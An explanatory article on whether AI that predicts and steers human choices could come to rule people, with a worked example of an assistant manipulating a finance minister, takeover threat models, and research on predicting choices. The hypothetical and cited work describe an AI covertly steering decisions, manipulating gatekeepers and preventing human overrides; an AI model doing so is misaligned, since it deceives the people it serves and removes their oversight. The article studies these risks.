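# AI that predicts and controls human decisions, and whether that would enslave people

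## The scenario and the argument behind it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think a highly capable system could come to rule people without force. It would learn to predict people's choices and use the predictions to steer those choices toward a target that someone else has set, until human decisions made little difference to events. Novelists described versions of this idea long before anyone could build such a system, and computer scientists, philosophers and historians have since taken it up. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as how well a model can forecast a person's next choice and how much advice changes what people choose. The rest is a question of political philosophy, which is whether "enslaved" is the right word for people who do as they wish when something else has shaped their wishes.

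Suppose a finance minister has worked with an AI assistant for two years. The assistant sorts the minister's papers, recommends decisions, and records how the minister responds to each one. The records show that the minister cuts almost every spending request by a tenth, agrees to more in the evening than in the morning, and rarely reverses a decision after announcing it. Now suppose the assistant's outputs push toward spending 90 million on a new data centre, whoever or whatever set that target. The assistant recommends 100 million and places the paper in the evening folder. The minister, pleased to be saving public money, cuts the sum to 90 million and signs.

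If *t* is the target and *d* is the change that the minister will predictably make, the assistant recommends *t* − *d*, the minister adds *d*, and the result is *t*. Here *t* is 90 million and *d* is −10 million, so the assistant recommends 100 million. It makes no threat, and every figure it gives about the data centre's merits could be true. The method depends on *d* staying the same. A minister who notices the padding may start cutting by a fifth, and the result is then 80 million until the assistant revises its estimate. If the minister varied the cut at random, the assistant would hit the target only on average.

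### Six premises

It is a long way from one padded budget line to the rule of a whole society. The argument needs six premises to cover the distance:

1. AI can predict human choices well.
2. What an AI can predict, it can steer.
3. An AI would have reason to steer.
4. Its influence would last and grow.
5. The influence would reach enough people to decide what a society does.
6. People who live under such influence live in subjugation, meaning the lasting rule of a power they cannot contest.

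Each premise can fail even if the others hold. People may be too inconsistent for any model to predict well. Even good prediction may not give control. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse to the second but cannot change when it happens. Similarly, if a minister will vote against a bill whatever anyone says, the vote is very easy to predict but impossible to change. Steering a choice requires the harder task of predicting how it would change with the message. The probability of the wanted choice has to differ between message A and message B, and the system has to know which message makes it more likely. A record of past choices does not necessarily contain that information, since it may only show what the minister did after the messages he or she happened to receive.

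A system could also be skilled at influencing decisions and have no reason to use that skill. If it did use it once, the effect might wear off, or the minister might change supplier. Influence over individuals may also not give a system control over a group, for example if every member of the cabinet has a different assistant and the assistants push in different directions.

Unlike the first five premises, the last can't be settled by experiment. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) starts from "power-over", a standard notion in political theory. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the players, deciding how they train and where they play, but they consent and are better off, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales uses "domination"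 only for illegitimate power-over and stays mostly neutral on what makes it illegitimate, though one likely factor is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. On this account, somebody could accept the first five premises and deny the sixth. Denying it would be harder for republican philosophers, who hold that even a kind master enslaves people.

The five factual premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and independence is doubtful. A system good enough to model a minister's reactions is probably also better at keeping the minister's trust, which would raise the joint probability. The argument can also sometimes work with weaker premises. A casino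 makes money on roulette without predicting any single spin, and a system that made each voter only slightly more likely to choose one candidate could similarly decide a close election. Poor prediction of individuals therefore weakens the argument about the minister more than the argument about the electorate.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and control

Much confusion in this debate comes from using "persuasion", "manipulation" and "coercion" interchangeably. Persuasion changes beliefs or choices by offering reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. The assistant persuades if it lays out the costs of two sites, argues for the cheaper one, and leaves the minister free to check the sums. Manipulation is steering that bypasses the person's judgement through deception, hidden aims or the exploitation of weaknesses. The assistant manipulates if it saves the paper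 for the hour when the minister is tired. Coercion changes a choice by force or threat, such as a threat to give the minister's medical file to the newspapers unless the minister signs. Steering excludes force and threats, so coercion falls outside the scenario, although a ruler might use both steering and coercion.

To control someone's decisions is to reliably get them to make particular choices across varied situations, adjusting when they deviate. A single successful trick would not amount to control. Suppose the minister refuses the data centre outright. The assistant's next briefing raises it again through a colleague the minister trusts. When that fails, the assistant includes it in a regional jobs plan, which the minister approves.

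This agrees fairly closely with *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on cybernetics and control theory. The paper defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a loop of sensing the relevant part of the world, deciding what to do next, and intervening. It also takes what the paper calls requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. An assistant that could only pad its figures would have very little variety. It would have a good deal more if it could also choose the timing, the messenger and the framing.

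Under these definitions, an adviser can control a decision without manipulating anyone. An adviser who always prevails through honest, excellent arguments controls the outcome as surely as one who prevails through trickery, and whether that is objectionable is one of the harder questions in the subject. People can also lose control without an AI gaining any, as Chin and colleagues observe. If the assistant gave the minister confused and contradictory advice, nobody would be in control, and the ministry might stop achieving anything.

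### Who does the steering

The scenario comes in three versions, and they differ in where the target comes from.

In one version of the scenario, the AI has aims of its own, but only in the sense that its behaviour reliably pushes toward some outcome that its makers and users did not choose. Bales uses "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. In a footnote, Bales mentions a quieter variant, in which AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs. People would still cast the votes and sign the papers. Bales does not count this variant as "disenfranchisement", meaning humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, but thinks it raises similar issues.

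Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a system devoted to human welfare, which would have no reason to destroy people, could have a reason to ensure that they never use their power to override it. Lowering the chance of an override need not hurt anyone. Clark restricts the claim to systems that treat their goal as settled. A system that is uncertain what its goal should be has a reason to seek human correction instead.

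In another version, people use the AI to steer decisions. The minister's assistant might serve its vendor, a foreign intelligence service or a rival in the same party. The premise that there is a reason to steer then needs no theory of machine motives, because people have often had political reasons to control others' decisions. Strictly speaking, the conclusion also changes, since the rulers would be humans, whom other people could in principle identify and remove.

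The remaining version is a drift that nobody intends. Officials follow the assistant's advice because it is good, they stop training people to work without it, and after some years nobody at the ministry can form an independent view. Bales describes a related possibility, in which AI spreads into so many areas that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape. Chin and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and others (2025) on how ordinary incentives could move economies, cultures and states out of line with human preferences. The word "steering" fits drift least well, because no one has chosen the outcome. The nearest thing to a target is often a commercial measure such as time spent or clicks, which somebody chose without intending its effects on users.

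Experts' disagreements cut across these versions. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort published views into three camps, though they warn that many experts hedge between them. One camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, probably ending in extinction or permanent subjugation. Another expects the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all the others, mainly by military means. The third expects AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning civilisation, and its members worry about mass manipulation and concentrated power. Someone can therefore expect manipulation on a huge scale and still reject the idea that machines will rule. Bales, who takes the takeover question seriously, guesses that AI will not insatiably seek power.

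### Where the idea comes from

According to Clark, the idea that machines might manage humanity rather than destroy it goes back to fiction. In E. M. Forster's story, a Machine keeps people alive and supplied until they cannot live without it. Jack Williamson's Humanoids have instructions to serve people and guard them from harm, which they take literally.

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), adds prediction to the scenario. Four great computers, the Machines, run the economies of the Earth's four regions. When small things start to go wrong, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking directions from a computer and, Byerley believes, ignore them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that their disobedience makes no difference, because each departure from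 a Machine's directions becomes data for the next problem. The Machine works out how far and in which direction an executive will disobey, then biases its next answer by just enough that the disobedience produces the right result. The *t* − *d* in the example of the minister's budget is the same correction.

The Machines also arrange for the Society's members to lose their positions, though gently. Calvin thinks they decline to explain because the knowledge would make people unhappy. Byerley protests that in that case mankind "has lost its own say in its future". "It never had any, really," Calvin answers; it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and the fortunes of war. Her reply is still a common objection to the sixth premise, but it is incomplete because weather, unlike the Machines, does not study people and adjust to their resistance. In the story, the Machines also cannot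 make mistakes or be fed false data, and they have absolute control of the economy, so their rule does not rest on clever advice alone.

Twenty years later the idea had moved from fiction to the laboratory. Journalist Brad Darrach's *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and on the hopes and fears of people in the field. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's founders, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, which was badly wrong. He also said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He was talking about dependence on machines in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences, and compared switching off such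 a system to cutting off a country's food supply. His warning supports the premise about lasting influence but has little to do with persuasion. The article also reports an expectation that diplomats would in time give up their own judgement to computers that forecast Soviet policy by simulating the Soviet state and the personalities in power there, so that predictions about one government would guide another.

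In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, lists six "superpowers", tasks at which an AI might excel so much that the skill becomes strategically decisive: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. An AI could use it to recruit human supporters, talk human gatekeepers into releasing it from confinement, or persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. Bostrom mostly treats manipulation as a tool for gaining power, but in one passage it is nearly enough by itself. He imagines a frontrunner so far ahead that it induces other nations to disarm through a superbly designed propaganda campaign for global unity, and he doubts that there would be a cogent moral objection if the intention were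 to benefit everybody. Anyone who accepts the sixth premise has to disagree or explain why good intentions make the difference.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) applied the argument to software already in use. Social media companies typically design the algorithms that select content to maximise the chance that a user clicks. Russell argues that changing users' preferences to make them more predictable serves this objective better than showing them what they already like, because a predictable user can be fed items that reliably get clicks. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme would also serve the objective. This reverses the order of the first two premises. Asimov's Machines predict people in order to steer them, whereas Russell's algorithm steers people to make them easier to predict. If both effects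 are real, each would strengthen the other. Russell also blames such algorithms for, among other things, the resurgence of fascism, but the reasoning about clicks is not enough to support that much larger claim.

At Davos a few months later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari put almost the whole argument into one sentence (*Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, 2020). He said that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, can manipulate them, and "can ultimately make decisions for us". He also offered a formula, B × C × D = AHH, in which biological knowledge (B) times computing power (C) times data (D) equals the ability to hack humans (AHH). Multiplying the factors makes sense because all three are needed, but the formula has no units and can't be used to make predictions.

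Harari's examples are more useful because they belong to different versions of the scenario. In one, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing has the complete personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, including their weaknesses and corrupt dealings, and can control the country without soldiers. In another, North Koreans wear bracelets that reveal whether they are angry while they applaud the leader, and those who are angry go to the gulag. The bracelets are a tool of coercion, and the personal histories would be too if their owner used them for blackmail. In the mildest example in the speech, which is also the closest to the minister's assistant, people already rely on algorithms for news and for guidance on what to watch and buy, and may before long rely on them for guidance on where to work and whom to marry.

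## How AI models predict what people will choose

An assistant that files a minister's papers and notes each response builds up a long transcript of what it showed the minister, what the minister decided and what followed. Psychologists have collected similar transcripts from volunteers for decades, and researchers have recently used them to turn language models into general predictors of choice. This work is the most direct evidence on the first premise, that AI can predict human choices well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known of these predictors, Centaur, which is built from an ordinary language model.

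### From an experiment to a prediction

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Predicting a choice becomes the same problem once someone writes the choice as text.

The team therefore began by transcribing 160 psychology experiments by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then recording what the person saw, chose and got in return on each trial. In one example from Binz and colleagues, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C. The person presses C and loses 8 points, presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and wins 1 point. Other participants chose between a guaranteed 3 points and an 80 percent chance of 4, forecast the weather from tarot cards, or picked the odd one out from a tablet, a fox and a vent. The collection,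 called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by just over 60,000 people.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on these transcripts. At each choice, the model received the transcript up to that point and assigned a probability to each possible continuation. Training raised the probability of the key the person had pressed. The team counted only errors in predicting choices, not errors in predicting the instructions or scores, so that the model would learn human behaviour rather than the wording of experiments. They left Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

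The team tested the model on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whose data they had kept out of training. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

### What the scores mean

The usual score in this field is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability *p* to the option the person chose, the penalty for that choice is −ln *p*, and the score is the average penalty, in nats. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, so lower scores are better.

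Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reproduced Centaur and measured an average log loss of 0.524 nats across 38 tasks. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the options people chose was e^(−0.524), or about 0.59. Confident mistakes lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, a model that gives the chosen options probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The 0.59 also differs from a hit rate, since a model that gave 0.59 to the chosen option every time in a two-option task would always rank that option first.

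Whether 0.59 is impressive depends on the number of options. Random guessing gives 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. The tasks in Psych-101 have different numbers of options, so a single average over all of them is hard to interpret. The average also depends on how it is calculated. The original Centaur paper reports 0.44 nats, or a typical probability of 0.64, but it averages over individual responses, which gives more weight to experiments with more data.

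No model can get a perfect score either, because people do not always choose the same way twice. Suppose a person who sees the same pair of lotteries many times takes the safe one 70 percent of the time, with no detectable pattern. The best possible model assigns the safe lottery a probability of 0.7 each time, and its average loss is still 0.61 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.54. Researchers use the term "noise ceiling" for the best score any model could get on a given set of behavioural data. A model that scores 0.59 could therefore be poor or almost as good as possible, depending on the noise ceiling.

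Comparisons between models on the same task are safer. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with untrained Llama and with specialist cognitive models, equations that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. The table gives average scores in nats.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
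| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the third row, guessing at random among three options would give a loss of 1.10 nats, so the specialist model hardly beat guessing, while Centaur did much better. But the specialist was at a disadvantage because the team had fitted it to a two-option version of the task. In the last row, Centaur improved on Llama, but a loss of 1.65 nats means it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of only 0.19, which is far too low to predict answers reliably.

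### Small models and unfamiliar tasks

Centaur's size matters little for familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Training on human choices improved the scores of the eight models they compared most closely by an average of 0.188 nats. Increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters within one family improved scores by only 0.019 nats. With enough added trainable parameters, models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar kinds of experiments. Adding more data also had diminishing returns. Four successive doublings of the training set improved the largest model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats.

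When large and small models all stop at nearly the same score, they may have reached the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate it, but they also note that the training method could be limiting the models, in which case the choices still contain structure that another method might find.

Oh and Gobet also tested the same eight models on unfamiliar tasks, using eighteen experiments from Psych-201, a successor data set with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The models' scores, which had been within 0.03 nats of each other on Psych-101, now ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 nats, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model that had seen none of the human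 data. Prediction thus already takes little computing power where somebody has plenty of records of people doing the same kind of thing, such as clicking on adverts. A minister's decision about a new kind of crisis is closer to the unfamiliar tasks, where the models are weaker but larger ones still do better.

Developers build an AI assistant by training a base model to continue text, then training it further to be helpful and correct, which is called post-training. In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted human responses worse than their own base models in nearly every comparison. On average, the difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but in one model family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The reason may be that people make mistakes and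 use shortcuts, while post-training teaches a model to give the right answer. This is only a weak obstacle to AI that predicts and controls human decisions, because base models kept improving from one generation to the next, training Centaur on human choices improved its predictions even on new tasks, and an assistant could use a separate model to make predictions.

### Does the model use the task or the person's habits?

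People tend to repeat their choices. Somebody who has pressed B five times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without any information about what B is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns, since it beat specialist models even when it was given no psychological task.

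Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it does best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to output the letter J, or deleted everything except the choices. With no instructions or false ones, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks, and with only the choices it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. The false-instruction test is the least convincing of the three, because the rest of the transcript shows a person who is not pressing J every time, and a good predictor should arguably give that behaviour more weight than the order. Centaur also predicted best with the original text on every task, so it made some use of the instructions.

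Oh and Gobet ran a finer test. They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli (what the person saw), feedback and past choices, and removed these in steps. In the important step, masking, they kept the layout of every trial but replaced the details with vague phrases, so that a particular shape became "a shape" and a particular score became "some points". If the models needed only past choices, or only the layout, masking should have made their predictions only slightly worse.

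Their measure was the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives:

R = (ln *k* − score after removal) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the log loss from guessing at random, which is 0.69 nats in a two-option task. For example, if a model's loss in such a task is 0.50 with the full transcript and 0.53 without the instructions, R is 0.16/0.19, or about 0.84. The actual average R over 27 experiments was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with the past choices alone. Masking the content accounted for about three quarters of the total drop in R.

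A negative R means that the model did worse than guessing, which suggests that masking the text disrupted its predictions as well as removing information. The training data had contained no text like this, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates how much the content contributes to the predictions. The models were also smaller relatives of Centaur. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that habit explains everything. Xie and Zhu's finding about choice history held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the 27.

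In a second test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the trained models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where each set of objects is independent of the last and order should not matter. It did change them in an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur itself on nine studies of how programmers read code, a task far from anything in Psych-101. Centaur matched human responses better than Llama did, depended less on earlier responses and benefited more from information about the task.

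The dispute matters for steering because only a model that uses what the person was shown could learn how a different briefing would change the minister's decision. Laboratory data are unusually good for learning this because the experimenter mostly decides what each participant sees, whereas a minister receives papers for many reasons that also affect the decision. However, Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments with slot machines and lotteries, where little is at stake.

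### Forecasting one step and running ahead

Centaur is scored on predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real previous choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model has to continue from its own choices instead. The task has two slot machines, one paying out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these rates swap after fifty rounds. If a player chooses the first machine for fifty rounds and the second for the next fifty, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices. The same rule would never switch machines if it had to continue from its own choices.

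Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less to the swap when it played alone, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner, not from people, which weakens the result somewhat. In another task, which did have human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left to use what they learned, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence that Centaur behaves like a human when run alone, because it resembled people in total reward and in how much it explored to reduce its uncertainty. A model can evidently match people on overall measures while missing how their behaviour changes with the situation. That would be a serious fault in a model meant to stand in for people while another system practises steering them, because there would be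 no real choices to correct its predictions.

Psychologists also object that Centaur explains nothing. Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that it proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably fit any behaviour with some regularity, including behaviour that no human mind produces. They add that nobody has given volunteers the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so the model and the people never did quite the same task. Orr and colleagues describe Centaur in a later comment, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), as continuing stories about people in experiments, whatever the experiment. These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they weaken the first premise less, because that premise needs only good predictions and an assistant that works through written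 briefings deals mostly in text.

Models may not need special training to predict choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task, and some predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur without any training on the task. The paper argues from this that accurate prediction is not evidence of human-like thinking. The result also means that the ability to predict such choices is less rare than the effort behind Centaur suggests.

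### One person or the average

Predicting how many people will make a choice is much easier than predicting what each person will choose. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters will choose candidate A. A model that gives every voter a 60 percent chance of choosing A forecasts the total exactly. But its average log loss on individual votes, where lower is better, is 0.67 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, because it doesn't distinguish A's voters from the rest.

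One popular way to make a model predict an individual's choices is to give it a description of the person. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201 by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. The benefit was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. However, the model could already see the person's earlier choices in the session, so the test measured what a description adds to a record of behaviour, and a few dozen real choices may make the description redundant.

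Richer descriptions of people improve predictions, at least of their opinions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, as each participant. Its answers matched the participants' about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing 0.69 by 0.81 allows for this noise ceiling and shows that the simulations were about 85 percent as accurate as the participants at reproducing their earlier answers. The simulations did less well in economic games, where people decided what to do with money.

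Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a "digital twin". *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) compared people with their twins in nineteen studies. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, but so were simulations that used only demographic facts, and the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because, if most people answer a question similarly, a model can be accurate by giving everyone the usual answer, though it will be wrong about the people who differ. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the twins had learned something about individuals, but not much.

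An assistant could also work out what a person is like without asking. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had language models read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guess attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. Personality is harder to infer. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, compared a chatbot's estimates with people's scores on a personality questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation toward revealing topics and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural, so the estimates accounted for about 19 and 5 percent of the variation in people's scores. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

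The failure of personal descriptions on Psych-201 suggests that knowing someone's traits is not the same as knowing what they will choose. As Oh and Gobet point out, neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person from one experiment to another, so a model cannot learn from these data sets whether somebody who is cautious with lotteries is also cautious with strangers. The minister's assistant would instead have a record of thousands of decisions one person made over several years, and none of these experiments measures how well a model could predict that person's choices from it.

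## What limits the prediction of human behaviour

Choices in a laboratory follow one another within seconds, but a system that ruled people for years would seem to need much longer forecasts. There are three main reasons to doubt that it could make them. Even detailed records of people's lives are poor predictors of what happens to them later, small unknowns may grow into large ones, and people who learn of a forecast can defy it.

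### Forecasting lives

The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The organisers gave 160 research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had joined a training scheme. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

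The score was R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everybody. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that squared error fell by 20 percent, so the typical error fell by only about 11 percent (√0.8 is about 0.89). A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or household at age nine, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the data lacked information that no technique could supply.

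To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical. Better algorithms and more training cases reduce only learning error, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with the same record. For example, the predicted grades for one boy, Charles, were 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. Nothing recorded by age nine could have revealed that he would be attending an online school and that, that term, he would move from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games.

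However, any claim that something is "irreducibly" unpredictable depends on the information available, as Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that day-by-day records allow accurate individual predictions. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sentence whose words are jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses. They trained it on Danish registers and predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat the other methods by 11 percent. That score is still far from 1, and because death is rarely a choice, it doesn't show how well the model would predict decisions.

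Having a child is closer to a decision. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model using government registers, trained on about 4 million people, identified 64 percent of those who had a child, but 45 percent of the people it picked did not have one. A transformer in the style of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. The best model using a survey of about a thousand people identified 66 percent, and only 9 percent of its picks were wrong, but births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the task easier.

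Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they wanted children. A model given only those answers beat 62 percent of the entries that used the survey. This is encouraging for anyone building an assistant, since users tell assistants about their plans. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and found that it explained only part of the shortfall.

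Language models have since improved on some forecasts. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on records of the lives of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's life up to some point, the model predicted the next recorded event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional method. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent. Some of these events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service after its start. The model's predictions of when a particular event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average.

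These results are strong evidence that a system could not plan somebody's life decades ahead, but much weaker evidence that the minister's assistant would fail. The assistant has to predict a reaction to the next briefing, and it gets feedback the same day.

### Chaos

Better records might reduce the errors in life forecasts, but *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days, and a million times more precisely adds twenty. Weather simulations similarly become less accurate than historical averages after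 about ten days. No instrument can remove the error entirely, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure atoms.

Chaos may also make human brains hard to predict. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or regularly. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty until it affects behaviour, or some more stable level of organisation stops this. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term.

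This argument is sound for exact forecasts, but steering people may not require them. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Amsterdam at noon on a particular day next July, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January. The minister's habit of cutting requests by a tenth is a regular pattern of this kind. The people Park and colleagues surveyed twice mostly repeated their answers, so any chaos in the brain leaves many attitudes intact. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. People sometimes change in this way, for example after a bereavement or a religious conversion.

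Readers raised other objections in the comments on the post. One pointed out that people cope with weather largely by handling whatever happens, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the regions where its path is most chaotic. Another argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Someone replied that this is true only if the controller keeps intervening, since a chaotic system drifts off target once the controller loses contact. One commenter suggested that if human minds work like that, a nature retreat would be enough to remove the influence. Another observed that ordinary people already manipulate each other without superhuman forecasts.

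### People who react to a prediction

People can change their behaviour in response to a prediction about it. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong (*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, 1965). If the predictor announces that this person will choose A, the person chooses something else. Keeping the prediction secret does not help if the person knows the predictor's data and can do the same calculation, because they can work out the prediction and again choose something else. The data must therefore imply either a wrong prediction or none at all.

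In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. They see no reason to believe it. The predictor must work out what the chooser will calculate, which includes the chooser's calculation of what the predictor will calculate, so the more work one side does, the more the other has to do. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, but if the predictor can't finish, it has to guess.

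A minister usually could not out-calculate a large computer. But Scriven also describes a defence that needs no calculation, choosing at random. With *n* options, the predictor is then right only one time in *n*, but the minister loses the benefit of choosing well. Doing the opposite of whatever is predicted is a worse defence against steering, at least when there are two options, because an assistant steering the minister towards B can announce that the minister will choose A.

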